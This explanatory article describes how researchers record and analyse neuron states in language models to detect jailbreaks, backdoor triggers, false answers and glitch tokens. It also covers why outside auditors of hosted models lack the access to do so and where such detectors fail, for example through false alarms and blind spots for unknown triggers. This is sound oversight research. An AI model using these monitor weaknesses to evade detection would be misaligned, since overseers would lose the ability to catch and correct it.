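# Neuron-state analysis of language models, and why outside testers of hosted models cannot use it

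## Neuron states, and who can record them

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write answers, essays and code, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one fragment and appends it to the text. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them slightly after each prediction until the predictions are good.

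Testers usually send a language model prompts and judge what it writes. In neuron-state analysis, the tester instead records the numbers that the network's internal units take while it processes a prompt. The tester then looks for patterns that the answer does not show, such as signs that the answer is a lie or that a phrase in the prompt has triggered otherwise dormant behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that all these numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Many testers cannot get the numbers at all, because the company that owns the model runs it on its own servers and sends back little more than text.

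### One prompt, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in a form that researchers who study model internals still use.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the prompt "Diagnostic services play an" through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

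A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a token of English text averages 3.94 characters, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The network starts by looking up the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt.

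From then on each token in the prompt has a running list of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream. The model has 32 layers. Each takes the residual stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of that layer's attention step and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of its feed-forward step. Because layers only ever add, whatever an early layer contributes stays available to all the later ones, unless one of them adds its negative and so cancels it.

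Attention is the step that passes information from one token to another. Each layer of the 8B model has 32 attention heads, which run in parallel. For the current token, a head scores every token up to and including that one. The score is a dot product (multiply two lists entry by entry and sum the results) between a "query" computed from the current token and a "key" computed from the token being scored. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. It uses these weights to average information from all those tokens, then adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The embedding of "an" is the same in every sentence, so in the example, attention is how the residual stream at "an" can hold anything about diagnostic services.

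The feed-forward step works on each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 14,336 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream and multiplies its own fixed list of 4,096 weights by that number. The layer then adds the results to the stream.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream at the final token by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 128,000 entries in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If entry k has logit y_k, its probability is e^(y_k) divided by the sum of e^(y) over the whole vocabulary. For the example prompt, the most probable next word was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A user sees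 the word "essential" but none of the computation that produced it.

### What a neuron computes

In older networks a neuron took the dot product of its input with one list of weights and replaced any negative result with zero. Most recent models have gated neurons instead. Shazeer proposed the common variety, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. A SwiGLU neuron has three lists of weights, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. If x is the residual stream at the current token, rescaled to a standard size, then the neuron's value is

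h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and the layer adds h × w_out to the residual stream.

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Suppose the gate dot product is 3 and the input dot product is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so h is about 5.7. If the input product is −2 instead, h is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. If the gate product is −3 and the input product is 2, Swish gives about −0.14, so h is only about −0.3 and the neuron contributes very little.

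A neuron's value therefore measures how well the residual stream at one token matched two fixed patterns, and how much of a third pattern the layer added in response. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the three weight vectors across 12 models and discussed how to interpret neuron values. The sign matters, since a strongly negative value is as much a response as a strongly positive one. Slightly negative gate products also let through a small value of the opposite sign, which has a visible effect in some neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to add more of what they respond to, while those in later layers tend more to remove it. The same value of 5.7 can thus mean that a layer is adding to a concept or removing it, depending on the neuron.

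A neuron state is the set of values that some chosen neurons, or other internal units, take at a given token. "Activation" is the broader word for any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Many researchers use "hidden state" for all of these values or for the residual stream in particular. This loose usage can cause confusion. For example, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3-8B as having 4,096 neurons per layer, which is the width of its residual stream; its feed-forward layers have 14,336 neurons each. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that uses it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing distinguishes a single entry from any other direction in the stream. Individual feed-forward neurons are distinguished from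 other directions because the network applies Swish to each neuron separately.

Neuron states are easy to confuse with weights and attention patterns. Weights are stored parameters that stay the same from prompt to prompt, whereas neuron states exist only during a run and differ at every token. An attention pattern is an activation in the broad sense, but it shows which tokens a head drew on and little about what the head took from them.

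A gradient measures sensitivity: how much some output would change if one internal number changed slightly. It can be tiny for a neuron whose value is large, when nothing further on depends on that neuron. Shilov and colleagues combine the two quantities to find the neurons that count for a given prediction. They score each neuron by

| h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

where p is the probability of the predicted token. The score is a rough estimate of how far the log-probability of the prediction would move if the neuron's value fell to zero.

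The fourth is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text of intermediate steps that many models write before a final answer. The model samples this text the same way it samples the answer, and the text may leave out some of what the network has computed. Arora and colleagues give a small example from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, using questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step, and altering those neurons' values changed the model's answer.

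### Recording the values

Recording neuron states requires no change to the model. Standard neural network libraries let a user attach a hook to any component of the network. A hook is a short function that the library calls each time the component runs, passing it the component's inputs and outputs. The hook copies these numbers to memory or disk, which doesn't change the result of the run. A hook can also return different numbers, which the rest of the network then uses instead. Researchers use this to set neurons to zero and see what stops working, or to take the activations from one prompt and insert them while the model processes another.

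A feed-forward layer ends in a matrix, the down projection, that multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's output vector and sums the results. A hook on the input side of this matrix records the separate neuron values, while one on the output side records only the sum, which combines 14,336 contributions into 4,096 numbers. Earlier studies that compared neurons with other units used the output side. When Arora and colleagues switched to the input side, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for subject-verb agreement.

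How much data does a recording produce? Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released on December 6, 2024, is a convenient case because its dimensions are public. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, lists 80 layers, 28,672 neurons in each ("intermediate_size"), a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and a number format of two bytes. The first two figures agree with the table for the 70B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The sum is then

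80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neuron values per token
2,293,760 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 megabytes per token
4.6 megabytes × 1,000 tokens ≈ 4.6 gigabytes

A thousand tokens of English are about 4,000 characters, or two pages, so the recording is roughly a million times larger than the text. After about 30,000 tokens, it is larger than the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Recording the residual stream once per layer takes less space, at 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 values per token, or 1.3 gigabytes per thousand tokens. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, also compute fewer neuron values for their size, because they divide most of their feed-forward layers into groups of neurons, called "experts", and run only a few groups for each token.

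Large studies therefore keep only a small part of what they compute. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to search for groups of neurons. Storing all 458,752 neuron values of Llama-3.1-8B at one token of each prompt would have taken about nine terabytes. They looked only at the last token and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers.

Hardly anyone outside research saves activations, which stay in the processor's memory only for a moment. For these reasons, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks them among the most short-lived evidence in an investigation of an AI incident. Someone who has the model's weights and the exact tokens can recompute the same activations later, apart from small rounding differences. An investigator with only a transcript cannot, and if the provider has since updated the model,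 sending the same prompt again tests a different version.

### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

The simplest form of neuron-state analysis would assign each neuron one meaning, such as anger or falsehood, and a tester would watch the relevant neurons. Some neurons do behave like this, but most that researchers have examined respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions neurons in vision models that respond to clusters as far apart as "poetry" and "dice". It also cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's value. GPT-4 may have described some neurons badly, or the descriptions may have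 been too short, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning. It does show that a tester of GPT-2 would have learned little from a one-line label for each neuron.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the ideal case, in which each neuron responds to one recognisable feature of the input, such as the colour red. They then train very small networks on artificial data to study when superposition occurs instead.

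An example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Let each feature be a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When B alone is present, the two neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. The first neuron would also be −0.5 if C alone were present, so identifying B takes the whole state. The state's dot product with B is 1, and with A and C it is −0.5. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the two false readings and leaves only B. When A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads at half strength. This effect is called interference, and it results from packing features together. The abstract of *Toy Models of Superposition* gives sparsity as the condition that makes packing worthwhile, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, so features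 seldom coincide. Language meets this condition well, since few sentences are about dice and even fewer are about both dice and poetry.

Writers often conflate polysemanticity with superposition. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to more than one feature, while superposition is the theory that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But a network with exactly as many features as neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions lay at an angle to the neuron axes.

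Either way, the remedy is to read many units together. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit. A researcher reads it by taking its dot product with the recorded state, as with B above. Some methods train a small classifier, called a probe, to find the direction that best separates, say, true statements from false ones. Others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each state as a combination of a few of them. Most of the work on detecting lies, triggers and test awareness uses methods of this kind, often on the residual stream rather than individual neurons.

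Two studies from 2026 suggest that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues asked how many units are needed to reproduce a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. When they used a better scoring method and recorded neurons at the input to the down projection, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the choice almost perfectly, matching sparse autoencoders on the same layers. Neurons are also more practical because they are the model's own units, whereas a learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, needs extra training and only approximates the states it rewrites.

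Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They linked neurons that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts and split the resulting graph into clusters. One cluster, made up of six neurons in six different layers, supplies words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". When the researchers set these six to zero, the model's most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial", which cannot follow "an". They repeated the test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The median divergence was 4.99. In another test, they kept the six, plus four neurons that score among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. They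 removed the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, and the predictions barely changed, with a median divergence of 0.053.

The result is better evidence for reading neurons in groups than for a dictionary of single neurons. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage because the others make up for it, so a tester who watched a single neuron could easily misjudge its importance. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and for that of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. On the remaining 90% or so, either the computation involves more neurons than the method allows or the search missed the group. Verb agreement, arithmetic and closing brackets are also simple behaviours with a clear right answer, and neither study has evidence on whether deception depends on so few neurons.

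### Black box, grey box, white box

All of this requires a tester who can attach a hook. The terms for testers with and without this access come from software testing, where white-box testing means testing a program with sight of its code, and black-box testing means giving it inputs and checking the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to audits of AI systems. The parallel is imperfect because source code consists of instructions that a person wrote, often with comments, while a neural network consists of numbers. White-box access to a network therefore provides the material for an analysis but no understanding of it.

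With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. For the example prompt, the tester gets "essential". With grey-box access, the tester also sees some intermediate information, such as the full written reasoning or the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the next most likely ones. The log-probability of "essential" is the logarithm of 0.75, or −0.29. With white-box access, the tester can read activations, gradients and weights, and so can find the six neurons and switch them off. The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights to do this. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the parameters, and this works equally well for neuron-state analysis.

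The boundaries of the grey box move from author to author, and a report that a tester had "grey-box access" can mean quite different things:

- Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a view of some neuron activations as grey-box, and the model's raw written reasoning as black-box.
- Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, place the written reasoning in the grey box, together with logits and samples of internal logs.
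- Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Such a company has its own logs, instructions and records of the actions the model took, but no view of the model's internals.
- Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, treat the grey box as a scale from dark to light, and hold that access to the activations of particular layers would already be enough for sparse autoencoders and several related methods.

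Casper and colleagues include neuron activations in their definition of grey-box access, but their table of techniques lists the study of internal mechanisms only from the de facto white-box level up. They use token probabilities as their example of grey-box access because that is the common case. For neuron-state analysis, the label matters less than whether the tester received activations and from which layers.

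The developer of a model has white-box access because it holds the weights and runs the machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has white-box access to that model. To get Llama 3.3 70B, a user gives Meta some contact details and accepts a licence. The remaining obstacle is hardware, because 140 gigabytes of weights do not fit on an ordinary graphics card, though versions with four bits per parameter take up about a quarter of the space. The download leaves out the model's history, such as its training data. Brundage and colleagues include this information in their definition of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

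A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and can be reached only through an interface. Its paying customers have black-box access, or limited grey-box access if the interface returns some log-probabilities. The customer's size makes little difference. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example, a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search all its own logs but cannot inspect the model that produced the advice. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company get no more access through the interface, but they can download the same weights and record the neuron states themselves.

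Outside testers usually have access closer to a customer's than to the developer's, even though many of them work at the developer's invitation and see a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators are often limited to a model's queries and outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and cannot examine its activations, gradients or weights. Brundage and colleagues, whose 2026 report has co-authors from several testing organisations, describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. These testers therefore usually cannot record neuron states in the models they test, although a student with a few rented graphics cards can record them in a far less capable downloaded Llama model.

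## Anomalies as departures from normal activity

A neuron state means little on its own, since a value of 5.7 may be normal for one neuron and very rare for another. Testers therefore record states on a collection of ordinary inputs, called the baseline, and compare new states with those. An anomaly is a state that would be improbable if the input came from the same source as the baseline.

Anomalies and faults, which are wrong or harmful outputs, can occur separately. Given a recipe in Icelandic, a model may enter a state far from any in an English baseline and still translate the recipe perfectly. When it repeats a popular misconception, its state may be ordinary, because the misconception appeared many times in its training text. Looking for anomalies helps a tester only to the extent that anomalies coincide with faults.

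### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. A bug in a line that never runs can't show up in the results. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted this idea to neural networks, where code coverage is almost useless because the same few lines of matrix arithmetic run for every input. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

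neuron coverage = (neurons whose value exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a network with six neurons, of which four have activations above 0 and one has an activation above 0.75. Its coverage is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

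Pei and colleagues argued that ordinary tests miss errors because they seldom activate certain combinations of neurons. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cars and faces might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Few photographs contain a red nose, so a tester may never notice that the network mistakes clowns for cars. To find such errors, the researchers took unlabelled images and several networks trained for the same task, then used gradients to alter each image until the networks disagreed and idle neurons became active. A disagreement meant that at least one network was wrong, so the images needed no labels. The search found thousands of errors in 15 models. One driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

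This kind of coverage does not define normal activity. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) added a definition by recording each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data. It divided that range into equal sections and counted how many the tests reached. It called anything outside the range the corner-case region, and a single out-of-range neuron was enough to place an input there. That rule works badly for large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its range on an ordinary token, an out-of-range value would occur about every two tokens.

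Ma and colleagues found that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. They took this as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to expose defects. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued instead that earlier studies had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, with high coverage contributing little, since adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage measures divide so finely.

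Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly. They modified two standard attack methods to spread activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight image and driving networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with how often the sets fooled the networks in only 2 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers advised testers to be wary of generating tests to maximise coverage, but did not conclude that it is useless.

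Researchers studying language models have mostly asked whether coverage can reveal attacks. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested four open-weight models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 more prompts of various kinds. Coverage studies often use "neuron" loosely, and here it includes the outputs of attention layers. Paraphrases of questions already in the set raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.16% on average. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, raised it by 15.23%. In the feed-forward layers, jailbreaks raised coverage by only 2.96%.

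The gap in the attention layers looks useful, but coverage might rise simply because jailbreaks are strangely worded, as many use elaborate templates. Coverage also rose in the two models without safety training, which have no refusals to get around.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of unusual input from the effect of a wrong answer. The researchers made two altered copies of each of 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. In the noise copy, a small change such as "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer the same. In the error copy, a similar change, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", made the answer wrong. Across several measures and types of model, the error copies added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise copies. In GPT-type and Llama-type models, for example, the noise copies pushed a further 21.8% of neurons above their highest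 training value, and the error copies 22.6%. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to identify which inputs caused errors.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's values over all the tokens of an input, which could hide a brief spike at one token. Their study is still the best evidence on the question, because its noise copies provide a control that earlier studies lacked. Coverage is a poor way to find faults, but it did track the diversity of a test set, passing 26 of 33 checks on how widely the inputs were spread and 30 of 33 on how evenly they covered the categories. It is therefore a reasonable way to notice that a test set is repetitive.

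### Distance from a baseline

Coverage describes a whole set of tests. To judge a single prompt, a tester needs to measure how far its state lies from the baseline. For one neuron, the usual measure is the number of standard deviations between its value and its average:

z = (h − μ) / σ

where h is the neuron's value, μ is its mean over the baseline and σ is its standard deviation.

Checking neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the baseline, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. In the readings (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 13% of ordinary inputs are at least that far out on a given neuron. But in (1.5, −1.5) one neuron is far above its mean while the other is far below, which almost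 never happens in the baseline.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a state x, a baseline mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of neurons varies together, it is

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (1.5, 1.5), d² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 ≈ 2.4, so d ≈ 1.5.
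For (1.5, −1.5), d² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so d ≈ 6.7.

Because the two neurons move together, their difference, x₁ − x₂, has a variance of only 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. At (1.5, −1.5) the difference is 3, or 6.7 standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, about 31% of ordinary inputs lie at least as far out as (1.5, 1.5), but only about one in six billion lies as far out as (1.5, −1.5).

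Real models have far too many neurons to apply the formula directly. For a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 neurons, Σ has about 103 million different entries. It also has no inverse unless the tester has recorded more states than there are neurons. Zhou and colleagues ruled out a coverage measure based on Mahalanobis distance because it requires the model's states on all its training data. The states for just 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. In practice, the baseline is therefore always a small sample of the training data.

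A common shortcut is principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which states vary most and drops the rest. This can discard the direction that reveals an anomaly. In the two-neuron example, states vary most along the sum x₁ + x₂. A tester who kept only the sum would get 0 for (1.5, −1.5), which is exactly average.

The formula also assumes that ordinary states form a single cluster around one mean. A language model handles code, poetry and small talk, which probably produce several clusters. A state in the empty space between them could be close to the overall mean and still be very unusual.

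### Hidden-state forensics

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, applied a related idea, which they call hidden-state forensics, to jailbreaks, false answers and backdoors (behaviours planted in a model that a particular phrase sets off). They first compared states in the last layer of Llama 2, measuring the distance between two states by how poorly they correlate. The average distance between an ordinary query and a jailbreak was 0.333, about twice the 0.167 between two ordinary queries.

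The detector itself works in three steps:

1. Run ordinary and abnormal examples through the model and find the layers where their average activations differ most in direction.
2. For each prompt, record the activations in those layers at the last input token. A "Lite" version keeps only the number of units above a threshold in each layer, much like neuron coverage for a single prompt.
3. Train a small neural network on these records to separate ordinary from abnormal, with a different network for each threat.

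The researchers tested the detector on four open-weight models, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-7b. For jailbreaks, they trained it on 400 ordinary queries and 400 attacks made by four methods, then tested it on 100 new prompts from each source. Average accuracy was 97.43% for jailbreaks, 91.96% for backdoors and 82.69% for false answers. On two collections of jailbreaks absent from its training data, accuracy was between 91% and 100% for the full version and between 71% and 100% for Lite. When it used a quarter of the layers, the detector added about 5% to the running time of the smaller models and 1.3% to that of the 70B model.

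The weakest results were on Truthful-QA, a set of questions that invite common human falsehoods. Lite did little better than guessing, and the full version averaged 67.96%, compared with close to 100% on two other sets of false answers. The prompts probably explain the difference. The other two sets came with a passage of background knowledge, so a false answer contradicted text the model had just read, while a Truthful-QA falsehood often had no such text to contradict. The researchers supplied the true and false answers in all three sets, so the experiment measured how a model's state changes when it reads a falsehood, not whether the state reveals that the model is about to produce one.

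A larger difference from anomaly detection as defined above is that Zhou and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled examples of each threat, so the results show that known attacks leave recognisable states. They suggest, but did not try, modelling ordinary states alone and flagging departures, which a tester would need to do to detect a threat nobody has seen before. All the ordinary queries for the jailbreak test also came from one collection of plain questions and instructions. A harmless prompt with an odd format, such as a long role-play, might look more like an attack than like anything in that collection.

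### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens, which are tokens that a model cannot handle properly, are a simpler case because the anomaly comes from a single entry in the model's vocabulary. When asked to repeat one, the model may produce a different word, evade the request or output nothing. People on LessWrong first described glitch tokens in models such as GPT-2, with examples that included "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd". Glitch tokens probably arise when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so that some tokens hardly ever appear in training and the model learns little about them.

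Li (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined 7,895 glitch tokens from open and commercial models and found that their embeddings cluster together. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They used hooks to record attention patterns and feed-forward values during the first run of the network for each prompt. After principal component analysis, the feed-forward values for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. The differences were largest in the later layers, roughly 19 to 31 of 32.

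Zhang and colleagues used these records to train a classifier on a small labelled sample of tokens, then used it to screen the rest of the vocabulary. Its F1 score averaged 0.86 across five open-weight models. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens with the share of glitch tokens that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then shifted abnormal feed-forward values towards the range of normal tokens, and about half the glitch tokens began to work. This result is better evidence than the detection score because it shows that the unusual values helped cause the failures.

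In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) searched for glitch tokens in GPT-4 using only its public interface, which returned the five most probable next tokens and their log-probabilities. Waligóra instructed the model to repeat each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. On average, GPT-4 gave its top choice a probability of 97.85%, which served as the baseline. The method flagged a token if the top two choices were less than 50 percentage points apart, if more than 10% of the probability fell outside the top five, or if the probabilities were widely spread, as measured by entropy. Waligóra then repeated the request ten times for each flagged token and confirmed 478 glitch tokens. The search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

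One of them was "atrigesimal". When Waligóra used it as a function name in a short program, GPT-4 replaced it with five different names in a single answer, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel", though it correctly predicted that the program would print 42.

The two methods ran on different models, so their scores are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used internal states to find where in the network the trouble grew, which they could then target for repair. Waligóra needed only token probabilities to find hundreds of glitch tokens in a model whose internals were not visible. However, Waligóra's filter detects only hesitation, so it would miss any token that the model confidently replaces with another, and the number it missed is unknown.

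Even repairing glitch tokens may not require internal states. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does not change the models but splits each glitch token into smaller tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models, about 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The paper also cites reports that glitch tokens still occur in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

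However, glitch tokens are unusually easy to test from outside. The vocabulary is a finite list, the right answer to "repeat this" is known in advance, and the fault appears immediately in the output. Someone looking for a hidden trigger has none of these advantages. There are about two quadrillion possible sequences of just three Llama 3 tokens, and the tester may not know what a triggered answer would look like.

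### Rare faults and false alarms

An accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a prompt. If a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are bad, a detector that catches 99% of bad prompts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would flag 99 bad prompts and about 10,000 good ones.

Bad prompts flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
Good prompts flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
Share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

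Someone who investigates the alarms will check about 100 harmless prompts for each bad one. The error rates are realistic. The jailbreak detector of Zhou and colleagues wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary queries on Llama 2, and Lite wrongly flagged as many as 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The jailbreak test of Zhou and colleagues had four attacks for every ordinary query. In that mixture, with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, 99.7% of alarms would be real. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of the million prompts.

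The detector would have to flag only about one good prompt in 10,000 for half its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of ordinary prompts, and a test with 100 provides almost no evidence of it.

Waligóra's search is a real example. The first pass flagged only about 1% of good tokens, but 1,143 of its 1,621 alarms were false. This did little harm because the second pass was automatic and cost $5.39. A second check can help with prompts too. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the 9,999 false alarms would fall to about 100, and 98 of the bad prompts would still be caught. But a second detector that reads the same activations is likely to make many of the same mistakes, and a check by a person is slow.

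The problem of false alarms is worst when a detector monitors live traffic. A tester who chooses the prompts can make bad ones as common as they like, for example by writing hundreds of suspected jailbreaks, and a much larger share of the alarms will then be real. This doesn't work for a fault whose trigger the tester cannot guess.

### Choosing the baseline

The same state can be ordinary or unusual depending on the inputs a tester compares it with. Even good behaviour may stand out against a baseline of everyday questions. In the 2024 coverage study by Zhou and colleagues, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached raised attention-layer coverage in Llama 2 by 10.37%, compared with 3.20% for paraphrases and 18.87% for jailbreaks. Llama 2 is trained to refuse such requests, so much of that increase may come from the model refusing as intended. A tester looking for successful attacks would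 therefore want refused requests in the baseline.

A baseline that is too broad creates the opposite problem, because faults that are common in it begin to count as normal. In the two-neuron example, if 10% of the baseline inputs had produced unusual states, half of them at (1.5, −1.5) and half at (−1.5, 1.5), the variance of the difference between the neurons would rise from 0.2 to 1.08, and the distance of (1.5, −1.5) would fall from 6.7 to 2.9. A tester who collects "ordinary" inputs without checking the model's answers may therefore build a detector that misses the faults it is supposed to find.

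The frequency of glitch tokens also depends on whether they are counted in text or in the vocabulary. They are rare in everyday text, but they made up a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary in the repetition test. Tang and colleagues used a broader definition, which included any token that a model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By that definition, glitch tokens made up 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. Language models are known to have trouble counting characters even in common words, so some of these tokens may be no more unusual than the rest of the vocabulary.

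A company that runs a model can draw its baseline from the prompts its customers send. Outside testers, even those with an open-weight model, have to guess what ordinary use looks like, usually from public collections of questions.

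## Detectors trained to find lies, errors and bias

Comparing a state with a baseline can show that it is unusual, but not what is wrong with it. A tester with examples of a particular fault can instead train a detector for it. The simplest kind is the linear probe, and most of the lie detectors in this section are linear probes or larger versions of them.

### From labelled examples to a score

Building and using a linear probe takes five steps:

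1. Collect examples and label each one, say as an honest answer or a lie.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activations at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over the answer.
3. Find a direction along which the two groups differ.
4. Score a new state by taking its dot product with that direction.
5. Flag the state if its score is above a threshold.

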